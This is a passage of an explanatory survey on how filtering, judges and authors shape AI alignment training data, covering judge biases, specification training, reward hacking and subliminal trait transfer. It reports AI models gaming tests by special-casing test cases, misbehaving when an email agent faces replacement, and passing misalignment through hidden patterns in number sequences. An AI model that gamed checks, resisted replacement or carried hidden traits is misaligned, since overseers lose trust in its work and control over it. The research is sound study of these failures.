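In a small experiment, Li and colleagues trained two copies of a Llama model on the same conversations about cheese, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The conversations fitted both explanations, so the documents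 determined what each copy learned from them.

They then tested two larger models on dilemmas like Anthropic's, in which an email agent learns that it may be replaced. As a baseline, they used SFT modelled on the first stage of deliberative alignment:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate of misbehaviour | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment | 48% | 14% |
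| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The documents helped most when there were few conversations. With 41 million tokens of documents, a model needed 10 to 60 times fewer conversations to reach the same result. As the number of conversations rose to 80,000, however, the Qwen3 model trained on conversations with reasoning caught up, and both versions came close to zero. The documents may therefore save a developer from making a large set of demonstrations, but this test can't show whether they still help when such a set is available.

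Li and colleagues also tested what a specification should contain. Models trained on five bare rules sometimes twisted them to justify harm, which Qwen2.5 did 20 per cent of the time. Adding more detailed rules reduced that rate to 12 per cent, while explaining the reasons behind the original rules reduced it to 2 per cent. In the boiler case, a model trained only on the rule "never hide a fault" might defend "routine adjustment" as technically true. That defence is harder to make if the training also explains that the inspector relies on the log to keep people safe.

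*Specalign* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) turned a specification into preference comparisons instead. The method samples 8 to 13 rules from OpenAI's published specification. One model plans an attack on them, a second writes requests designed to provoke a violation, and a third tries to answer within the rules. When a judge finds a violation within five turns, the bad answer becomes the rejected response. The model in training is then shown the rules and answers the same request, and that answer becomes the preferred response.

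The researchers made ten such datasets, each with between 277 and 720 pairs. After training, average compliance with the rules rose from 0.73 to 0.80 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.89 to 0.93 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.83 to 0.92 for GPT-oss-20B. These are useful gains from little data, but the test requests targeted the same sets of rules as the training data, and a language model scored the answers. The results are weak evidence of how a model would behave when it has something to gain by breaking the rules.

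### How far the training generalizes

Seven months after Anthropic published the advice results, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". The post, from the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside the company's models, adds that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Several experiments with specification documents have shown similar limits.

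Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, built a fictional task in which a model chooses ships for trading runs. Some models trained on 190 million tokens of documents about a charter of fair rules, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13 per cent. In conversation, both models still endorsed the charter about equally often.

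The result is less surprising than the percentages make it look, because the other 98 per cent of the examples gave no evidence about which goal to prefer. It should still worry developers who rely on a filter. In the earlier calculations, 17 per cent of the data the filter kept was bad, even when one sample in five was good before filtering.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the documents described but the later training never demonstrated. A GLM model trained on the charter followed these rules 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for one that wasn't. For a Gemma model, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. The benefit shrank when the documents described the rules without examples of an AI following them, so explanations alone were a weak substitute for demonstrations, at least in this task.

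The type of document may matter too. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a March 2026 experiment that trained a model similar to o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of fictional scenarios in which AIs choose to behave well. The researchers then gave it reasoning training without any safety data. The model did better on multiple-choice questions close to the scenarios, but on realistic chat and agent tests it was no better overall than a model trained on stories of AIs behaving badly. Blackmail was one of the few exceptions. Unlike Anthropic's documents, these scenarios didn't teach a constitution, and no conversations about values followed them.

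Later training can also remove the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, used synthetic documents to teach a small Llama model compassion for animals. The model scored 77 per cent on their test, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers. However, the documents supplied about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples.

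## What biases do filters and authors put into data?

Filters often select on unintended properties, such as an answer's length or its resemblance to the filter's own writing. A model trained on the kept data learns these biases along with the intended criteria. Authors introduce biases too, and these are sometimes harder to notice because there are no rejected examples to compare with.

### Length, formatting and position

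A judge that prefers longer answers can be right, because they often contain more. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four models summarize 200 *Guardian* science articles and four judges compare the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74 per cent of decided comparisons, although winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. The researchers then used a program to count the words and send back any summary that wasn't about a tenth of its article's length. The longer summary still won 57 per cent of the time, although the average gap was only about one word.

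Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, separated bias from quality more directly. They took pairs in which people had already picked the better answer, rewrote the worse one to be longer or better formatted, and counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts flipped. Extra length flipped 11 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66 per cent for the much older GPT-3.5. Among seven reward models, length flipped 12 to 38 per cent and attractive formatting flipped 20 to 50 per cent. Some of this is noise, because across all twelve biases tested, Claude changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong but also 291 from wrong to right. GPT-3.5 changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right.

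Other judges show almost no preference for length. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on a standard set of chat answers and found correlations below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, gave GPT-4o a detailed rubric that stressed correctness and relevance, and the model scored padded answers slightly lower than the originals (8.78 against 9.12 out of 10). GPT-4o-mini was a judge in both the *Guardian* study and the 21-judge study, so the task and the instructions probably explain much of the disagreement. A developer can't assume that a judge with no length bias on one kind of data will have none on another.

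Position bias varies just as much. When Zarei and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries and made the judge choose one, between 24 and 53 per cent of verdicts reversed, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. Judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, whether that summary came first or second. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 summary pairs on which Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order. The model favoured the second summary in 794 of them and the first in one. On the chat answers, its choices were within about four percentage points of an even split between first and second.

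Asking a judge the same question several times won't reveal position bias. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash almost always repeated their verdicts, yet had the largest position biases of all 21 judges.

The usual remedy is to show the judge the answers in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree. This doubles the number of judgements and removes many close comparisons, which are often the ones a developer most needs. Zarei and colleagues also let the judge answer "equal" and had it consider each criterion separately first. Together, these changes reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44 to 65 per cent. Length limits help with length bias, but some answers need the space. A strict limit on the boiler answer might remove the advice to take the boiler out of service.

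### A judge's own text, and model text in general

Judges also tend to prefer what they wrote themselves. A good model may rank its own answers highly because they are good, so Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight recent models each answered 620 medical questions from doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing who wrote them. For an answer by model $j$, the self-preference is

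$$D_j = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_k - r_j$$

where $r_j$ is the rank that its own model gave it, $r_k$ is the rank from judge $k$, and 1 is the best rank. The average was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. A rubric didn't remove the effect. Revealing the names reduced it by only 0.09 places, so judges weren't simply backing a name they recognized.

Familiarity is a likelier cause. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, measured perplexity, which is how surprising a text is to a model. A perplexity of 1 means the model predicted every token with certainty. For Llama-3.1 8B, the median was 1.32 on its own answers, 2.60 on answers from other models of similar size, and 7.04 on human answers. If a judge rates text higher partly because it is familiar, it should rate its own writing above other models' writing, and both above human writing.

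Schaffelder and Gatt then tested whether training data could change these preferences. They fine-tuned two Llama models on answers to the same questions, written by one model, several models, or the people who made the Dolly dataset. The fine-tuned models then judged pairs of news summaries in both orders, giving each summary a score between 0 and 1. Self-preference is the average score for the judge's own model's summaries minus the average for the others. Preference for model text is the average score for model summaries minus the average for human summaries.

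| Bias | No fine-tuning | Data from one model | Data from several models | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference, 8B judge | 0.258 | 0.193 | 0.159 | −0.013 |
| Self-preference, 70B judge | 0.238 | 0.122 to 0.179 | 0.115 to 0.126 | 0.060 |
| Preference for model text, 70B judge | 0.620 | 0.598 to 0.613 | 0.488 to 0.613 | 0.498 |

Human data reduced self-preference most, but it didn't clearly solve the problem. After training on it, the 8B judge picked summaries from every source almost exactly half the time, which would also happen if it could no longer tell good summaries from bad. The human data also weakened the models' refusals of harmful requests and lowered the quality of their answers. The 70B judge kept most of its preference for model text, although some of that preference may be justified, since Zarei and colleagues cite earlier work in which model summaries of news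 often beat the reference summaries.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models on pairs of answers that two other judges had scored as equally good, and found that more capable models often favoured their own answers as much as less capable models did, or more. Scoring relevance, accuracy and other qualities separately reduced this bias by 31.5 per cent on average. However, *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong tendency for judges to pass answers from their own model family.

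For training data, self-preference matters most when a developer picks the best answer from several models or compares human answers with generated ones. If the judge's own model wrote every candidate, they all get the same advantage. A judge from another company avoids the direct conflict of interest, but another model from the same family may not. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested judges that read images as well as text, and the judge favored the related model in nine of twelve pairings of different Qwen-based models.

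### Hard cases drop out

A filter can keep an answer to a prompt only if at least one candidate passes. Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts. On 800 easy ones, each sample has a 60 per cent chance of passing. On the other 200, which tempt the model to do things like hide the boiler fault, the chance is 2 per cent. The developer draws $n$ samples for each prompt and keeps one that passes, so a prompt with pass rate $p$ stays in the dataset with probability $1-(1-p)^n$.

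| Samples per prompt | Easy prompts left | Hard prompts left | Hard share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| 4 | 780 | 16 | 2% |
| 16 | 800 | 55 | 6% |
| 64 | 800 | 145 | 15% |
| 149 | 800 | 190 | 19% |

If the developer keeps every passing sample instead of one per prompt, only 0.8 per cent of the data comes from hard prompts, however many samples the generator produces. The developer can't detect this from the overall acceptance rate, which looks healthy at 48 per cent.

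The hard examples that survive filtering are also less reliable. Suppose 2 per cent of the hard samples and 60 per cent of the easy ones are actually good. With the earlier filter's 5 per cent error rates, 28 per cent of the hard examples it keeps would be good, compared with 97 per cent of the easy ones.

Dropping hard examples can improve the average result. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, removed preference comparisons that were too difficult for the model being trained and raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 9 to 16 per cent. Wibisono and colleagues describe earlier research on this question as contradictory. Either way, a model's score on a chat benchmark would hardly change if it stopped learning from the few prompts that could lead it to deceive someone.

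The simplest remedy is for the developer to list the prompts with no surviving answer, then draw more samples for them, improve the generator's instructions or have someone write the answers. At the earlier price of $17.25 for a human-written example with a second reader, writing answers for the 184 hard prompts that had no surviving answer after four samples would cost about $3,200.

### Variety, dialects and topics

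Even a slight preference in the judge can remove most of the variety from a dataset. Suppose half of a generator's answers use bullet points and half use paragraphs, all equally good, and the judge breaks ties in favour of bullet points. If the judge picks the best of eight answers, one in paragraphs survives only when all eight are in paragraphs, which happens 0.4 per cent of the time.

Generated candidates are often less varied than human writing even before filtering. The model answers that Schaffelder and Gatt collected were about three times as long as the human ones and shared more wording with one another, though their meanings were nearly as varied. Using several source models helped preserve variety in the fine-tuned model's output. But when they fine-tuned the 70B model on answers from several models, larger source models led to more responses that were both harmful and well written.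 They suggest that differences in the source models' safety behavior may have given the 70B model conflicting examples.

Filters for offensive or low-quality text have also removed some groups' writing disproportionately. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined C4, a huge pretraining dataset whose makers had deleted every web page containing a word on a blocklist. The blocklist removed 42 per cent of pages that a classifier labelled as African American English and 32 per cent of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6 per cent of those labelled as White-aligned English. Pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people were also among the most likely to be removed. Less than a third of the removed pages sampled in the study were in clusters of mostly sexual content.

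Replacing the word list with a trained classifier doesn't solve this. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) rebuilt the kind of quality filter used for GPT-3, ran it on articles from American high school newspapers, and found that it favoured schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. In toxicity classifiers, part of the bias comes from human labels. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that classifiers trained on such labels were up to twice as likely to call tweets by African Americans offensive as tweets by others. Annotators labelled fewer of these tweets offensive when they were told the tweet's likely dialect.

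This evidence comes from pretraining data and content moderation, but developers of alignment data use similar filters. If a laundry owner swears about the valve, a blocklist could remove the whole request. Reward models also react to statements of identity. When Zhou and colleagues added a statement such as "I am black" to the start of the better answer, seven reward models reversed 18 to 55 per cent of their correct verdicts. The other answer had no added statement, so the models may have been penalizing the odd opening as well as the identity.

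A developer can measure removal rates by dialect and topic, then loosen the filter or restore examples where the rates differ. Measuring by dialect requires another classifier to identify the dialect, and that classifier will make its own mistakes.

### How selection changes values

A filter doesn't need to assess safety to affect it. Suppose example $i$ has some attribute $a_i$, such as 1 if it contains a refusal and 0 if it doesn't, and a selection method gives it weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to one. Compared with the full pool of $N$ examples, the average of the attribute changes by

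$$\sum_i \left(w_i - \frac{1}{N}\right) a_i$$

Filtering leaves the average of an attribute unchanged only if the filter's weights are uncorrelated with that attribute. If thorough answers get higher quality scores, and careful refusals in the pool happen to be thorough, the filter will select more refusals even though the scoring criteria don't mention refusing.

*Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) measured the effect on Llama-3.1 8B. During fine-tuning, each method selected 10 per cent of the tokens from a pool of about 300,000 examples. One method picked examples the model predicted poorly, another picked examples with high quality scores, and a third selected for variety of subject.

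| Selection method | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Sycophancy errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Hard to predict | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 28.5% |
| High quality score | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 26.8% |
| Varied subjects | 69.4 | 82.3% | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| Quality score, attributes matched | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 25.2% |

The second and third methods differ by less than a point on the task score but by eight points in how often the model refuses harmful requests. A developer who chose between them on task score alone would also be unintentionally choosing how often the model refuses such requests.

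The selected data partly explains the changes. Long answers were 1.68 times as common in the high-quality selection as in the pool, and refusals were 1.47 times as common. Refusals were also 1.25 times as common in the hard-to-predict selection, but the model trained on it refused fewer harmful requests. So it probably also matters which requests the examples refuse and what else the selection contains.

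The last method in the table penalizes any selection whose mix of attributes differs from the pool's. It kept nearly all the gain in task score and avoided most of the side effects. However, it can only protect labeled attributes, and because it treats the original pool as the standard, it also lost the quality filter's gain in refusing harmful requests.

### Predicting what preference data will teach

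Some side effects are too specific for anyone to label in advance. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, look for them inside the model before preference training begins. Their company, Goodfire, develops tools for studying how neural networks work. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts:

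1. Run the preferred and rejected responses through the model and record which features are active in each.
2. Group features that tend to occur together, and group examples whose responses involve similar concepts.
3. Within each group of examples, measure how much more often a concept appears in preferred responses than in rejected ones.
4. Subtract the same difference for all other examples. This removes general effects, such as preferred responses being longer everywhere.

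Large differences suggest what the model will learn. The researchers tested the method on Dolci, the roughly 260,000 preference pairs made for Olmo 3, and compared its predictions with how the model's answers changed after DPO. The predictions explained about 90 per cent of the variation in general changes ($R^2 = 0.9$), but only 58 per cent of the variation in changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. Many of these kinds of prompt each make up only about 0.1 per cent of the data.

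The method in Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* found preference pairs in the Dolci dataset that taught the model to comply with harmful requests. In one pair, the user sets a drug deal in a fictional world, and the preferred response plays along while the rejected one refuses. After training on Dolci, models refused fewer harmful requests. In another group of examples, the preferred responses had more links to resources on sensitive subjects. The trained model also produced more such links, and almost all of the ones it produced were invented.

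Training also led the model to flatter users who asked grand but meaningless questions about physics, although its scores on general sycophancy tests barely moved. In the earlier study, by contrast, preference training on Olmo 3's pairs more than doubled sycophantic agreement in a seven-billion-parameter model. The two studies used different models and tests, so a developer shouldn't rely on a single sycophancy score.

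To test the method on a problem with a known cause, the researchers rewrote 5 per cent of the training examples to mention goblins. The trained model then mentioned goblins in about half of its answers. The method identified the cause, and several remedies greatly reduced these mentions.

The problems were easier to find than to fix. One remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward, $r' = r - \lambda s$, where $s$ measures how strongly a response shows the unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. When the method was reversed to reward refusals, it fairly consistently restored refusals of harmful requests in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. But of four problems tied to particular prompts, including the physics flattery, only invented links fell by a statistically significant amount, and they were not eliminated. Goodfire, which is building the method into a commercial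 product, reports these failures itself.

### What authors put into data

Authored data comes from a small number of people. InstructGPT used about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. LIMA's researchers wrote 200 of its examples themselves in a deliberately uniform tone. A team like that can agree on what a good answer looks like, but its members can also all make the same mistake. For example, if nobody on the team knows that a stuck relief valve can burst a boiler, a second reader won't notice that an answer fails to warn about it.

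A model can also learn its annotators' habits instead of the task. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied language-understanding datasets in which a few people had written most of the examples. Models scored higher when told who wrote each example, and they often did worse on examples from people whose work wasn't in the training data. Geva and colleagues recommend using different annotators for training and test data. Otherwise, a good test score may partly reflect familiarity with the writers.

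The effect may be smaller for preference comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on choices from some labelers and tested them on choices from others. Accuracy fell only from 72.4 per cent for labelers in the training data to 69.6 per cent for new ones. But OpenAI had hired all the labelers through the same screening process, so this doesn't show how well the reward models would predict the choices of people from other backgrounds.

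Vague instructions add another bias, because annotators have to fill the gaps with their own views. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers often validate AI judges against human ratings collected with unclear criteria. Three papers used the same set of rated summaries, but each described "fluency" differently to its judge, and one didn't define it. High agreement with human ratings is less reassuring if the people and the judge were applying different criteria.

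A model that writes data also has habits, such as Claude's overuse of the names Chen and Sarah and of "You are" openings, and it repeats them across the whole dataset. With 40 human writers, one person's favourite name affects perhaps a fortieth of the examples. A ban removes only the habits that someone has noticed, and the model may start overusing another name instead. Habits of judgment, such as when to ask for clarification, are harder to ban than names. The Google DeepMind model that asked for clarification about "What is 1+1?" had learned from examples that were each sensible on their own.

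### What a developer can check

The easiest check is to compare the examples a filter kept with those it rejected. For each attribute they care about, developers can divide its share of the kept data by its share of all candidates. A ratio of 1.5 for refusals would mean that the filter had made them 50% more common. It matters to calculate the ratio separately for each type of prompt, because opposite changes can cancel out. For example, a dataset could gain refusals of harmless requests and lose refusals of harmful ones while the total stayed the same. Authored data has no rejected examples, but developers can compare writers with one another, or first drafts with final versions.

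Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges are each wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time, but if they all make the same errors, it is still wrong 20 per cent of the time. Judges from different companies are therefore better than three versions of one model, though they may still share a preference for long answers or for text written by models. Changing the order, length and formatting of a few hundred answers will show whether they do.

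Some problems only become obvious when a person reads the examples. A random sample is a poor way to find rare ones. If a group makes up 0.1 per cent of the data, as many groups in Dolci do, a sample of 500 examples would probably include none from it. Readers can find more problems by looking at selected sets, such as prompts with no surviving answer, examples that judges disagree on, and examples with unusually high scores. It also helps to read rejected answers, since some, like sample 1 in the boiler example, need only a few more sentences.

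## What gets past a filter that makes no mistakes?

Even a filter that never accepts a bad answer can pass data that teaches bad behaviour. The filter checks one property of the answer, such as whether it is honest. A model trained on the answer imitates all of it, including the reasoning that led to the conclusion and small habits of wording. The reasoning and wording depend on the generator's instructions and earlier training, which the filter doesn't examine.

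### What the filter leaves unchecked

Suppose a developer gives the boiler generator a bad instruction, such as "Get the owner through the inspection, whatever it takes", and then keeps only the answers in which the generator refuses to hide the fault. A typical kept answer might include three sentences on what inspectors look for in a log and which phrases would satisfy them, then conclude that the owner should tell the truth. The filter correctly accepts it. The developer then deletes the instruction and trains a model on the request and the answer.

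Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the deleted instruction, $r$ the reasoning in a response and $o$ its conclusion. A perfect filter guarantees that every $o$ is good, but it leaves the reasoning distributed as

$$p(r \mid x, c, o \text{ good}) \quad \text{instead of} \quad p(r \mid x, o \text{ good})$$

The first thing that gets past such a filter is reasoning from a generator that was told to get past the inspector. Those instructions are not in the training data, so the trained model learns to reason this way about ordinary requests. Once people are using the model, no filter checks its conclusions, and reasoning about how to satisfy an inspector will sometimes lead it to write a false log entry.

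### Honest solutions that taught cheating

Azarbal and colleagues tested this in 2025 with programming problems. Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by making an exception for the wrong case. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. GPT-4o-mini did this 28 per cent of the time when the researchers told it to pass the tests even if that required such an exception.

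The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem to find honest ones and used a judge to remove any remaining cheats. The final set had only 146 examples, so they could check many of them by hand, and they found and removed two or three cheats that the judge had missed. They then trained GPT-4o-mini on the honest solutions without the instruction to pass the tests. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated significantly more often than it had before training. When they left the instruction in the training data, the same solutions made it cheat less.

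The most likely explanation is the reasoning that came before the code. Half of the kept examples mentioned the test cases, 32 per cent included a stated intention to pass them, and 20 per cent pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, the model noted that a test was wrong, considered adding a condition to get around it, and then wrote the correct program.

Training on the same data made GPT-4o cheat more, but it made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheat less. In every model, deleting the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it. One commenter suggested that training changes a model's reasoning more easily than its final answers, and that the answers then follow the reasoning. That would also explain why the models responded differently, because a model that already thinks about cheating has little to learn from the reasoning but can still learn from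 the honest code.

Other commenters were less convinced:

- One found the result unsurprising if most of the reasoning was suspicious. The researchers replied that it wasn't. In a random sample of ten, they judged two examples suspicious, one borderline and seven innocent.
- Another suspected that the filter had removed the problems where cheating came naturally, leaving ones where merely talking about it was the closest the model got. The researchers answered that ten samples usually included an honest solution even to those problems. The commenter pointed out that this helps only if they kept one solution per problem instead of all the honest ones.
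- A third doubted that the data was free of cheating. The researchers cited their manual checks and an earlier multiple-choice version of the experiment, which gave the same result and needed no judge.
- A fourth objected to the statement that this training produced nearly as much cheating as ordinary training on nothing but cheats. The ordinary training kept the instruction, so it may have taught the model to cheat only when told to.

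The most useful test not yet run is to train on the code without the reasoning. One commenter guessed that most of the effect would disappear, and the researchers agreed that the test was worth running. Until someone runs it, the experiment is good evidence that training on suspicious reasoning can do harm even when the answer that follows is honest, but weak evidence that training on honest code alone does harm.

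Perfect checks can still work well when the instructions are the same during sampling and training. *Steering RL Training*, a benchmark of remedies for reward hacking, tested a monitor that detected cheating with perfect accuracy. Penalizing the flagged samples or leaving them out of the training updates curbed the cheating, and the model performed at least as well as one trained where cheating was impossible.

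### Traits in number sequences

A careful reader could have noticed the talk about test cases, but *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where there seems to be nothing to notice. A "student" model trained on a "teacher" model's output picked up one of the teacher's traits, although the output had no meaningful connection to that trait. The full study appeared in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026).

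In the main experiment, the researchers told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls, then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removed the 23 to 38 per cent of the output that wasn't correctly formatted. They trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining sequences and asked for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. It chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. Numbers generated without the owl instruction had no such effect.

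Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers. The teacher this time was a copy of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, which is known to make a model behave badly in general. The filter also removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student gave misaligned answers to neutral prompts such as "hey I feel bored" almost 10 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of well-behaved teachers.

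The version closest to real practice used written reasoning about school maths problems. One check removed wrong answers, and a GPT-4.1 judge removed anything that looked even slightly misaligned. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time, some of which recommended murder.

In *Scientific American*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filters had missed meaningful references to the traits. Cloud replied that even the model that generated the numbers couldn't identify which trait they came from better than chance. Cloud and colleagues also put the training examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them, and its preferences didn't change. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so much of the signal lies in their order.

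A pattern can be invisible in each example and still affect training, because training adds up small effects from the whole dataset. Suppose a biased teacher chooses one of two equally good words 51 per cent of the time, while an unbiased one chooses it 50 per cent of the time. A judge who reads one answer learns almost nothing from the choice. Over 10,000 answers, the expected difference is 100 uses, or about two standard deviations. A teacher also makes many such choices in every answer.

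### Why a shared starting point matters

Students reliably picked up traits only when they started from the same model as the teacher. For example, numbers from GPT-4.1 nano didn't pass a preference to Qwen2.5-7B. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which passed traits to each other and reportedly began from the same weights.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that accounts for this. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's weights then move by a small step $\varepsilon\,\Delta\theta_T$. For an input $x$, let $J_x$ be the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs. The teacher's outputs on $x$ therefore change by about $\varepsilon J_x \Delta\theta_T$. If the student takes one training step to match those outputs, using squared error as the loss, its own weights move in a direction $\Delta\theta_S$ with

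$$\Delta\theta_S \cdot \Delta\theta_T \;\approx\; \varepsilon\, \mathbb{E}_x \lVert J_x\, \Delta\theta_T \rVert^2 \;\geq\; 0$$

up to a constant factor. A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher's step made it prefer owls, copying its numbers also moves the student towards owls, except in the rare case where the product is exactly zero. With different starting weights, the student mostly learns to imitate the teacher's original model, and the teacher's small change has no reason to point the same way.

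The theorem covers one tiny training step on complete, unfiltered output probabilities, whereas the experiments used many steps on filtered samples. It also doesn't quantify the effect. It does imply that a model can't pass anything hidden to an exact copy of itself. Only the difference between generator and student can transfer, which comes from an added instruction or extra training.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, looked for that difference inside two open models. A steering vector is a fixed direction that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. They found that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a closely aligned one. When they removed the vector from the teacher but kept the instruction, the numbers it generated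 passed on almost none of the preference.

This also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the vector to the original Qwen model never made the model choose the animal, and no student learned to prefer it.

### Rewriting can carry a trait

A model can still pass on a preference when it faithfully paraphrases text on unrelated subjects. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on subjects such as microscopes. A judge kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness, and a second judge disagreed with only about 2 per cent of those it kept. Training a student model on these paraphrases raised its preference for the chosen animal by 19 percentage points for dolphins and 11 for eagles, compared with training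 on a neutral model's paraphrases. The gain was two or three points for wolves and elephants, and the result for owls could have been chance.

They then had the dolphin-loving model paraphrase insults about dolphins, such as a claim that they are vicious bullies. Training on these paraphrases still raised the student's preference for dolphins by 18 points. Neutral paraphrases of the same insults made no clear difference, so the rise wasn't caused merely by training on text about dolphins.

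The rewriter's leanings can therefore enter a dataset even if the original text was clean. This matters for pipelines like Anthropic's, in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit a constitution. Gisler and colleagues didn't test the reverse case, where a well-behaved model rewrites a badly behaved model's output. The rewrite would replace much of the original wording, but it might keep its order of ideas and some of its phrasing.

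Human-written text avoids the part of the problem that arises when the writer and the student start from the same weights, but not the problem in the programming experiment. A contractor told to get the laundry owner through the inspection could also write three sentences about fooling inspectors before recommending honesty.

| Where the text comes from | Visible reasoning and tone | Hidden patterns specific to one model |
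|---|---|---|
| A person | Can carry bad aims | None |
| An exact copy of the student, no added instruction | Can carry the student's existing faults | Nothing new to pass on |
| A copy with another instruction or extra training | Can carry bad aims | Can carry the difference |
| A model from another family | Can carry bad aims | Little sign of transfer |
| A person's text, rewritten by a model | Depends on both | Same as for the model that rewrote it |

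A model that only picks among human-written answers might also leave a trace of itself in the dataset. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a hidden influence passed through binary preference labels. Blank and colleagues cite a method for choosing a subset of ordinary data that gives a student a bias the full set doesn't contain. Both effects were produced deliberately, however, and the known biases of ordinary judges are a more immediate worry.

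### Finding the responsible data

If reading the examples doesn't help, a developer can try data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a chosen behaviour. It compares the weight change each example causes with the change that would make the behaviour more likely. Weckbecker and colleagues tried three such methods on three models, with three animals per model.

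The best method, EK-FAC, worked well in some cases. When Qwen2.5-3B had acquired a preference for dogs from number sequences, training on the 10 per cent of tokens with the highest EK-FAC scores reproduced the whole effect. The method worked less well for elephants. Ranking whole examples instead of tokens gave weak results on a small Llama model and almost nothing on OLMo-3-7B, except for dogs. The researchers found no consistent reason for the differences.

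Another method usually did better on tokens. It looks for divergence tokens, the places where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers, which make up about a tenth of the data. But finding them requires training several comparison teachers. Both methods also require the developer to know which trait to look for, and a developer who knew that could just ask the student about it.

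Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, removed that requirement. Their method, STIFLE, has one teacher generate several datasets on different tasks, then trains a separate copy of the same base model on each and records how its weights change. Skills needed for one task should vary from dataset to dataset, while a trait of the teacher should leave much the same mark on all of them. The method therefore looks for a direction that is large on average but varies little:

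$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average weight change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary in each direction. Pushing the model far along $\hat{u}$ exaggerated the preference, and the model mentioned its favourite animal in answers about other things. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of skill.

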